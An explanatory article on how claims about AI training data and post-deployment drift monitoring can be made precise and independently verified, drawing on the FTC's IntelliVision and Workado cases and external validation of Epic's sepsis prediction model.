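# How Claims about AI Training Data and Monitoring Can Be Independently Verified

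## What would make a claim about data or monitoring checkable

Independent verification of a claim about an AI system means that someone other than the developer establishes whether the claim is true. These claims concern which data the developer trained the model on, how the developer tested it, and what happens to it after release, none of which users can see. Regulators, hospitals and courts act on such claims, and some laws, including the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013, require developers to make them.

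An *assertion* is a statement by a developer or user of an AI system about its data, monitoring or behaviour. Two common examples are "the training data is representative" (training data being the examples from which a model learns) and "model drift is monitored" (drift being change, after deployment, in a model's inputs, in the outcomes it predicts, or in the relation between them). Both are too vague to be shown true or false. The first leaves out which population the data should resemble, in what respects, and how closely. Almost any set of records resembles some population in some respect, so a developer could defend the assertion whatever the records contain. The second leaves out who does the monitoring and what they look at, so a dashboard that nobody has opened since launch could arguably count as monitoring.

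Much of the present discussion goes back to April 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) called on developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that are precise enough to be falsifiable and that evidence and argument can support or undermine. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations followed them. The proposal borrowed Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a safety engineering scheme used in the aviation, nuclear and defence industries. The claim is the property asserted, the evidence might be a test result or a design record, and the argument is the explicit reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. AI documentation can easily leave out the argument. For example, a chart of patients' ages is evidence, but it supports the claim that a dataset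 is "representative" only when combined with an argument about which patients the model will be used on and why age matters.

Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, including a task force on third-party auditing and standards for audit trails. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified and that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems. In March 2024, *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommended that audits should at least be able to test developers' claims about a system's performance, processes and controls. It did not recommend audits for every high-risk system, because NTIA considered the auditing industry still immature. Meanwhile, researchers worked on what a precise claim has to contain.

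### The parts of a checkable assertion

A checkable claim names the exact system and a date. Developers retrain models and add data, and a hospital may run a version that its supplier has since replaced, so "our model" can refer to several versions with different training sets. Populations also change. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, stress that data are always historical, so a sample that matched a population when it was collected may no longer match it.

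A checkable claim also needs a *criterion*, a stated test with a measure and threshold that decides whether the assertion holds. *Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) illustrates this with two invented companies that both promise "fairness across demographic groups". One defines fairness as statistically equivalent error rates across the relevant groups and collects test data for each group. The other only checks that its model takes no sensitive attribute as an input, so it misses that users' location is acting as a proxy for one. McGregor and Hostetler also warn that when teams set numbers late, they settle on whatever the available data can measure and the system can already achieve. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) offers a rule that requires setting the threshold early: take a decision *D* on evidence *E* only if Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*), where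 Conf is the confidence that the evidence warrants and τ is a threshold fixed beforehand. The paper leaves open how to compute the confidence, so the rule is useful in practice mainly because it requires fixing τ early.

A claim is checkable only if the evidence for it could show whether it is true, and a performance figure alone often can't. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that run the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a clinician overrides it, and keeps an audit trail. The second let clinicians use it where they liked and has only the accuracy figure. An outsider can test the first hospital's case for keeping the model but can do little to test the second's.

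Whether a claim can be checked also depends on who can obtain the evidence. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish documentation about a dataset from access to it. Access may mean asking whether a given item is in the data, seeing a subset, or seeing everything. They conclude that to judge how well training data represent a group of customers or society at large, an auditor needs full access or a sufficiently large random sample, not one the developer picks by hand. They find that current disclosure rules often require less than this, and that an outsider who can only query the finished model has great difficulty checking even the documentation.

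Finally, the developer should state what result would refute the claim. Developers have the most reason to leave this part out, and writing it down is a good test of whether the other parts are there. For example, if nobody can describe a finding that would make "the data is representative" false, the claim still lacks a criterion.

### What "representative" can mean

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four articles on representative sampling in 1979 and 1980. The articles, as Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur (2007), in *The William Kruskal Legacy*, describe them, trace how probability sampling grew out of a loose and ill-defined notion of representativeness. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, take six usages from the earlier articles:

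- Acclaim. The speaker recommends the data and gives no grounds.
- Absence of selective forces. Nothing in the collection favoured some cases over others.
- A miniature. Each subgroup has the same share of the data as of the population.
- Typical or ideal cases. A record stands for its group, as an average patient might.
- Coverage. Every relevant kind of case appears, in whatever proportion.
- A placeholder, which the writer makes precise later by describing the sampling method.

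The draft course text *Statistics and language* counts nine definitions of "representative" across the four articles. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduce these to three concepts that a reviewer can measure. Reflection compares the distribution of the sample with that of the population; coverage measures the diversity of the sample; and "representatives" measures how close typical cases lie to the members of their group. They omit acclaim, the bare assertion that data are representative, because it gives a reviewer nothing to measure. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, about 9% still relied on acclaim. About 61% appealed to coverage and only 14% to the miniature, a sample that matches the population's proportions, so a reader who takes "representative" to mean "in proportion" will often misread the claim.

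"Representative" can also describe either a sample or the method used to draw it. Chasalow and Levy recount that the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied it to the method in 1934. A sound method, in which every unit has a known chance of selection, can still produce a lopsided sample by chance. It can also produce a deliberately disproportionate one, which weights then correct. So a reviewer who inspects the sampling procedure and one who counts the records are checking different things, and both may be right even if they disagree. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word is rarely enough by itself.

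In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), representativeness typically means the ability of a dataset to support an accurate model for a target population. Checking this requires testing the model, and a dataset can be representative in this sense but not in the others, or the reverse. Shen and colleagues note that a developer can give extra weight to minority records during training, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

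For an outside reviewer the most useful definition is a relative one: data are *representative* if they match a named population on named attributes closely enough for a named purpose. The purpose matters because the miniature and coverage pull against each other, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a hospital's patients, and a developer draws a test set of 2,000 records in exact proportion. The test set is a faithful miniature, and it holds 20 records from the group. Suppose the model errs on 10% of the records both inside and outside the group:

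| | Records | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 1,980 | 198 | 10% | 8.7% to 11.3% |
| Small group | 20 | 2 | 10% | 1.2% to 31.7% |

The result for the small group is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly a third. Even if the rate were 20%, twice that of everyone else, the chance of seeing two errors or fewer would be about one in five. Measuring a 10% error rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 records from the group, which means a test set of 14,000 if the group is represented in proportion to its share of patients. The developer could instead oversample the group, but the test set would then no longer mirror the patients and its overall score would need reweighting. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) gives the usual advice that test data should follow the distribution the system will meet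 in use. This is right for the overall score but can leave a small group untested.

In a related comparison of training data, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard predicted the incomes of working Californians from census records, in which White people made up 62.2% and Native Americans 0.9%. From each training set they drew one sample of 31,306 people in proportion and another that favoured people unlike their neighbours in the data. The model trained on the second sample had a larger average squared error (0.832 against 0.792), but a measure of disparity between its predictions for White people and Native Americans fell from 0.240 to 0.164. A smaller disparity does not by itself mean better predictions for Native Americans, though a second measure that accounts for actual income also fell.

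According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European aviation safety agency expects data to follow a prescribed distribution, which statistical tests of fit can assess, and expects test data to cover the whole range of conditions in which the system will operate. Tests of fit work only where someone can specify the distribution. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

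With these choices made, "the data is representative" might become, for an imaginary hospital model:

> The developer trained version 2.3 on 40,000 records. On 1 March 2026, the share of those records from each sex, age band and recorded ethnic group was between 0.8 and 1.25 times that group's share of 2025 adult emergency admissions at the three hospitals that use the version. The separate test set, used to estimate error rates, held at least 140 records from each group. The hospitals' auditor can read all training and test records at the developer's site and gets the admission counts from the hospitals. The claim is false if any group falls outside the range or has fewer than 140 test records.

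The range is a ratio because a margin of two percentage points would let a group with a 1% share vanish from the training data altogether. The auditor also needs full access, because a random sample of 5,000 records would contain only about 50 from such a group, too few to reliably distinguish a 1% share from a 0.8% share. Even with full access, the auditor has to take the developer's word that these are the records that trained the model.

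### Kinds of drift, and four claims about monitoring

Write *X* for a model's inputs and *Y* for the outcome it predicts. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of drift:

- Covariate shift: the inputs, P(*X*), change while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. A hospital starts to admit older patients.
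- Label shift: the frequency of outcomes, P(*Y*), changes while the cases with each outcome look as they did before, so P(*X* | *Y*) is constant. Flu becomes commoner in winter.
- Concept drift: the relation P(*Y* | *X*) itself changes. After a new treatment guideline, patients with the same readings fare differently.

The kinds of drift matter to a reviewer because they show up in different data. Changes in the inputs are visible immediately, but concept drift may be visible only in outcomes, which take days or weeks to arrive in card fraud and months or years in some clinical settings. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) injected drift into about 590,000 transactions and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the true outcomes. Indicators that didn't need outcomes detected covariate shift and mixed drift in every monitoring window. They missed concept drift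 whenever the inputs stayed the same, as any monitor that uses only inputs must. Concept drift without a change in inputs is realistic because fraudsters try to make their transactions look ordinary.

A monitor can also raise an alarm over a model that works as well as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that accuracy and precision (the share of a model's positive calls that are correct) depend on how common the outcome is. For example, a model might flag 90% of flu patients and wrongly flag 20% of everyone else. If the share of patients with flu falls from 20% to 2%, the model's precision falls from 53% to 8%, even though the model itself has not changed.

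"Drift is monitored" can therefore cover at least four claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor exists | The program and its settings: quantity, comparison period, threshold | No program, or no threshold |
| It runs | Time-stamped logs, preferably in the customer's keeping | Unexplained gaps |
| It would detect a relevant change | Trials on data with a known change built in | More misses than the stated limit |
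| Someone acts on its alarms | Alarms matched to records of investigation, repair or retraining | An alarm with no response |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment. Having a plan does not show that a monitor exists, so the figure gives no assurance about the other three claims either.

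Dolin and colleagues propose a statistical test for detecting a drop in a model's performance after deployment. It checks whether *M*₀ − *M*₁ exceeds a tolerance τ, where *M*₀ is performance before deployment and *M*₁ is performance after. The tolerance is the smallest drop that would matter clinically. Because τ and the rates of false alarms and misses are stated, a second reviewer can rerun the same test. However, the test requires recent outcomes, and an overall average can hide a decline in one group of patients.

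An alarm, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is supposed to prompt investigation, repair or retraining. Detection and response can work against each other here. A very sensitive monitor will pass almost any detection trial, but Solozobov points out that false alarms wear away the trust of the people who have to respond. A checkable version of the sentence should therefore cover both:

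> Every Monday since 1 April 2026, a program at the hospital has calculated the share of the latest 200 confirmed cases that version 2.3 had flagged. It has raised an alarm whenever that share was more than five percentage points below the 85% measured before deployment. In trials with a deliberate ten-point drop, it raised the alarm at least 90% of the time. A clinical safety officer opened an investigation within seven days of each alarm. The hospital keeps the logs and outcomes, and its auditor can rerun the trials. The claim is false if the program missed a Monday, raised the alarm in less than 90% of the trials, or raised an alarm that nobody began investigating within seven days.

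With 200 cases, chance alone would set off the alarm in roughly 2% of weekly checks on an unchanged model, or about once a year. The claim covers only missed cases, so detecting a rise in false positives would require a separate monitor.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and independence

Even a well-formed claim can be checked poorly. A check is *repeatable* if the same reviewer gets the same result again from the same evidence and procedure, and *reproducible* if a different reviewer does. A reviewer is *independent* if their selection, pay, access and right to publish do not depend on pleasing the party under review.

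A check can be repeatable without being reproducible. For example, an auditor might count ethnic groups in the training records with a script that assigns every patient of unrecorded ethnicity to the majority, and get the same shares each time. A colleague follows the same written procedure, which doesn't specify how to handle missing entries, but leaves those patients out and finds one group outside the permitted range. NTIA recommended that auditors disclose their methodological choices, which would reveal this one. The reverse is unusual but can happen when a check relies on human judgement. Several reviewers may all pass a developer's documentation on first reading, and each may fail it on a second because they have learned what to look for. Inter-rater agreement measures how far reviewers agree beyond chance.

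Independence is also separate from repeatability. If a developer chooses and pays two auditors and gives both the same extract, with the awkward records removed, they will get the same figure every time, but their agreement is no evidence about the missing records. Conversely, an inspector with a public budget and full access, but no written criterion, may form an impression that neither a colleague nor the same inspector a month later would share.

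McGregor and Hostetler recommend giving test data to a separate verification team and keeping it away from the engineers who build the model. This guards against engineers tuning the model to the test, but the team may work for the same company. Outside auditors can also have conflicts of interest. In one of the paper's invented examples, a company pays its auditor a premium to become the "evaluation authority" for the whole market and gains a lead over competitors. Even if the auditor's measurements were reproducible, it would have a financial reason to keep that client happy. Brundage and colleagues had left open whether the audited companies, the wider industry or taxpayers should pay for audits. NTIA asked auditors to disclose their criteria for independence and suggested that a certification process might be needed.

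## Two US cases about false descriptions of training data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought two cases against companies that allegedly misdescribed the training data behind their AI products. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, and in April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Outsiders could measure how well either product worked, but they could not tell from the product what data its model had learned from. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations.

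### The substantiation standard

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1984 FTC policy, a company also needs evidence for an advertising claim before it makes the claim. The FTC can therefore show either that a claim was false or that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made it. The second is usually easier because the agency doesn't have to determine whether the claim was true. A successful case can leave that question open, because a company that makes a true claim without adequate evidence still violates the Act.

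The policy also makes advertisers responsible for ambiguity in their claims. IntelliVision claimed "zero gender or racial bias" without defining bias. In a statement published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, argued that the company therefore had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including that the software makes errors at equal rates across race and sex. Ferguson did not think this was necessarily the best definition, and mentioned others based on the developers' intentions or diligence. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises "representative" data would presumably need evidence for each reasonable meaning of the word unless it specified one.

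### IntelliVision and the "millions of faces"

IntelliVision's software let people unlock a home security system and a smart-home touch panel with their faces. From late 2018 to early 2024 its website advertised "model training with millions of faces", according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people, then used technology to create multiple variants of those images.

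Both figures could be correct if they count different things. The FTC did not publish the number of photographs or variants, so here is an invented training set of the same size:

| | People | Original photographs | Images including variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 99,000 | 198,000 | 1,980,000 |
| Smaller group | 1,000 | 2,000 | 220,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2,200,000 |
| Smaller group's share | 1% | 1% | 10% |

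The developer has made 10 images from each photograph of the larger group and 110 from each photograph of the smaller group, so it could truthfully advertise 2.2 million images. Variants with different lighting or angles may help the model recognise the same face in poor light, but they add no new people. The model still has only 1,000 examples of how people in the smaller group differ from one another. A reviewer will put that group at 10% of the data by counting files, but at 1% by counting people.

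"Faces" is an especially ambiguous unit because it can mean people or pictures of them. IntelliVision's website also mentioned "millions of images", which the FTC quoted but did not separately charge as false. The FTC charged that the company had not trained the software on millions of *faces*. According to Ferguson's statement, the true number was 100,000 faces, one per person.

None of these counts would show that the data were representative, because that depends on the population and attributes in question. Millions of people could all come from one region, while 100,000 well-chosen people might adequately cover the product's users. The FTC published no breakdown of the 100,000 by sex, age or ethnicity, so its case casts doubt on the size of the training set but provides almost no evidence about whom the set represented.

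The evidence on accuracy was much easier to get. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit and publishes the results. In its one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. NIST had found that many algorithms produce more false positives for women than for men, and more for West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones.

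IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC alleged that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and that in December 2023 they were not among the 100 best on false non-matches. The company had told trade customers that it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It did somewhat better in NIST's one-to-many test, which searches for a face in a database. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reported that an algorithm submitted in 2022 ranked 74th and 95th in two categories. The company did not name a test or a rank, so its claim gave no criterion to check it against, but on most readings these results would support it only weakly.

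Anyone could look up these results and find the same figures for the same date. But the results existed only because IntelliVision chose to submit its software, and the FTC didn't specify which submitted version, if any, ran in the home products. More importantly, the results could not show whether the claim about training data was true. High error rates for one group might come from having too few people from that group in the training set, but also from poor photographs or the design of the model. A top score would not have shown that the company used millions of faces, either.

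Checking that claim required information from inside the company. Sections 9 and 20 of the FTC Act let the FTC compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. The agency has not published the underlying records or explained how it arrived at the figure of 100,000, so outsiders have to trust it. Cryptographic proofs about training sets are one attempt to reduce the need for that trust.

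### Workado and the 98% claim

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold its detector mainly to marketers, students and other writers, at $49 a month for unlimited use. It advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate, "trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more", and able to detect writing from systems including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, however, Workado had not built or trained the model, and had not tested it on the sort of text its customers submitted. It had taken a free model that two Norwegian undergraduates had made for a thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Their training data had included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from the other systems that Workado named.

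Much of this was already public. The students' web page, Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, gives the size of the training set (20,000 items) and an accuracy of 98.2% on academic text. It also lists related models that they trained on Wikipedia introductions, so part of Workado's description would have fitted a different model from the same project. Workado's advertisements, as the FTC quotes them, did not name the model. With the name, ordinary customers could have compared the advertisements with the students' page.

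The students had also tested the model on non-academic text. On a mix of human and AI writing, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. When the FTC announced the case, it gave 53% as the "accuracy rate" and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that the model classifies correctly, and the 53.2% covers only the AI texts. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of each, the model must have classified about 95.8% of the human texts correctly, because (53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5, whereas a coin toss would get only half of them right. Workado's claim fails on either measure, but the FTC's announcement made the model look worse overall than the figures in the complaint do.

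The announcement also called the testing "independent". The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model, and the FTC cited no test of Workado's finished product.

A customer could have run such a test without Workado's help, because the company offered a limited free version. A detector that is 98% accurate on an equal mix of human-written and AI-written texts must catch at least 96% of the AI-written ones. A detector that caught 96% would miss five or more of 20 AI-written marketing texts in about one in 1,000 trials, whereas one that caught 53.2% would do so about 99% of the time. Because the tool highlighted individual sentences and gave probabilities, the tester would need to decide beforehand what score counts as a miss. The tester could have refuted the accuracy claim this way in an afternoon, but could not have learned what was in the training data.

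### What the orders require as "competent and reliable" testing

The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, a much lower standard than proof in court. Neither company admitted or denied the allegations. IntelliVision's order dates from 8 January 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). Workado's order dates from 21 August 2025. Neither order includes a payment, but each generally lasts 20 years, and each violation of an order could cost the company more than $50,000.

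Under the FTC's IntelliVision order, the company may claim accuracy or lack of bias only if it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. The FTC's Workado order uses a similar definition but refers to "competent and reliable evidence", which can include research and analysis as well as tests. The two orders differ more in the records they require:

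| | IntelliVision | Workado |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Source and number of images and of different people; any modifications | The data themselves, with their sources and distribution |
| Method | Dates, methodology and results | Protocols, reasons for the choice of measures, and statistical analyses |
| Fit with actual use | Demographic and skin-tone information, where applicable | Why the data suit the expected uses |
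| Overlap with training data | Not listed | Steps taken to avoid it |
| Contrary evidence | Yes | Yes |

The records listed in Workado's order would let a second reviewer recalculate a reported accuracy figure and judge whether the test suited the product. Rerunning the test would also require the same version of the software. Neither company's list includes that, although Workado's general duty to keep whatever experts consider relevant might cover it. IntelliVision must describe its test images, but its list does not include the images themselves. Its general duty to keep the materials it relied on may cover them.

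Neither order specifies how to measure accuracy or what score a product must reach. Two qualified testers could therefore follow accepted practice and report figures as far apart as 74.5% and 53.2% for the same detector. The orders help a reviewer repeat a particular test, but they don't ensure that reviewers who design their own tests will agree on whether a product is "accurate".

In practice, the FTC would have to be the second reviewer. Each company must produce its records within 10 days of a written request from the agency, but has no duty to show them to anyone else. A company's own employees can do the testing if they are qualified and objective. In its comment on the Workado settlement (EPIC, 2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, asked for independent third-party testing before the company makes any marketing claims. The FTC replied that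 evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order was already adequate.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to a provision on public statements but doesn't contain one, so the public may also have lost this safeguard when the order was drafted.

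The two orders do little to restrict claims about training data. The IntelliVision order prohibits misrepresentations about accuracy, differences between demographic groups and the detection of fake faces. It does not mention training data, and it requires the company to record the number of different people and any modified images only for tests. In Workado's case, the FTC disputed the claim about blog posts and Wikipedia, but its only formal charge concerned the 98% figure, and the order covers claims about effectiveness. A false statement about training data could still break Section 5, but neither order expressly requires the company to keep a record of what its training set contains, which a reviewer would need to check future statements about it.

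### The FTC's AI enforcement in 2026

The FTC under Ferguson has become more selective about AI cases. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency appears to have largely stopped pursuing AI companies over their products' capabilities. In a rare step, the agency also reopened and set aside on its own initiative a final order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant.

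Cases about deceptive marketing have continued. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the resolution of one against Growth Cave over claims about its "AI software". In March the FTC settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misleading small businesses about earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reports that the settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the operators would pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over a falsely advertised "Active Listening" marketing service. Unlike the two orders from 2025, these cover statements about data, though not about the data used to train a model. DLA Piper notes that they prohibit misrepresentations about the collection and use of voice data and about consumers' consent.

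The FTC has also moved into new areas. In July it proposed a policy under which companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

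## A hospital sepsis model and the claim that drift is monitored

The FTC's two cases concerned training data, which a company settles before it sells a product, whereas a claim that "drift is monitored" is about what happens after the sale, often on the customer's premises. The best-documented example is a hospital model for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of patient-record software, developed the model. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Researchers at several hospitals have been able to check the model largely without Epic's help, because the hospitals hold both the scores and the patients' records.

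### The accuracy figures for two versions

Epic released the first version in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

The best-known outside check is Wong, Otles and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. Only 183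 of the sepsis patients it identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Much of the gap came from definitions. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were an imprecise way to define sepsis.

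Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much such choices matter. They took 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020 and varied only which of the first version's predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
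| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A hospital that used the first row's rule one year and the second row's the next would record a sharp drop in accuracy, even if neither the model nor the patients had changed. Tracking drift therefore requires keeping the same rule throughout.

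*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version and got an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so nearly all the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences between hospitals or methods.

These figures are now partly out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92,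 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own figure for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, falls within the range the study found.

False alerts remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that arose within the next 12 hours. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital can't assume that another's threshold or baseline will suit it.

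The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers disregarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all the cases there. A monitoring report that didn't mention the exclusion would make the model look considerably better than it is for that hospital's patients.

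### The alerts of early 2020

Michigan was using the first version when COVID-19 arrived. The hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that they were getting too many alerts.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. It compared one week of data from three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with one week from three weeks after. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

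Researchers have given two accounts of what had changed. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and attribute them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That would be a change in the inputs, and the extra alerts might have been accurate.

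Cancelled operations can explain only part of the rise. The hospitals had 3,525 fewer patients. Even if none of those patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 daily alerts among the other 6,634 patients would raise the share only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unknown how many of those alerts were false. They add that even correct alerts might not have been useful, because hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection.

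Neither account mentions an automated monitor or a threshold set in advance. Staff noticed the problem and the hospital's AI governance committee acted on it, but this is weak evidence that the hospital would notice a change too gradual to bother staff.

### Three ways to measure drift

A common measure of change in a model's inputs or scores is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models. The user splits a variable into groups and records each group's share in a baseline period, *q*, and in the current period, *P*. The index is

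PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* / *q*),

where the sum runs over the groups. The 2020 alert counts, split into two groups, give a simple example:

| | Before | After | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 9.4% | 20.5% | 0.088 |
| Patients without an alert | 90.6% | 79.5% | 0.015 |
| PSI | | | about 0.10 |

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb. An index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. The change in early 2020 therefore only just counts as small. Five weeks after the first COVID-19 case, when there were 58% more alerts a day than in the baseline week, the index was still only 0.14. A monitor set to 0.25 on these two groups would have stayed silent throughout.

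The result also depends on how the scores are grouped. Splitting the scores more finely can raise the index but never lower it, so someone who chooses the groups after seeing the data can influence whether the alarm goes off. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small group can dominate the index, and if a group is empty in one of the periods, the index becomes infinite.

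The rule of thumb also doesn't adjust for sample size. If a hospital sorts 100 patients into ten groups of equal expected size, chance alone will push the index above 0.1 more than a third of the time. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to simulate thousands of samples of the same size from the baseline, calculate the index for each, and set the alarm at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

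A statistical test is a more direct way to check whether chance could explain a difference. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the user takes a variable such as patients' age and calculates the share of patients at or below each value in each period. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two periods' shares at any one value. The user then calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.

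With enough data, this test detects changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The probability of so large a gap by chance is 0.15%, so the test rejects the hypothesis of stability, although few bankers would call the customer base unstable. A sensible alarm therefore requires a change that is both larger than chance would explain and large enough to matter.

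The most direct way to check for drift is to compare the model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this for the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, using 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. They calculated the AUROC weekly and detected no drift.

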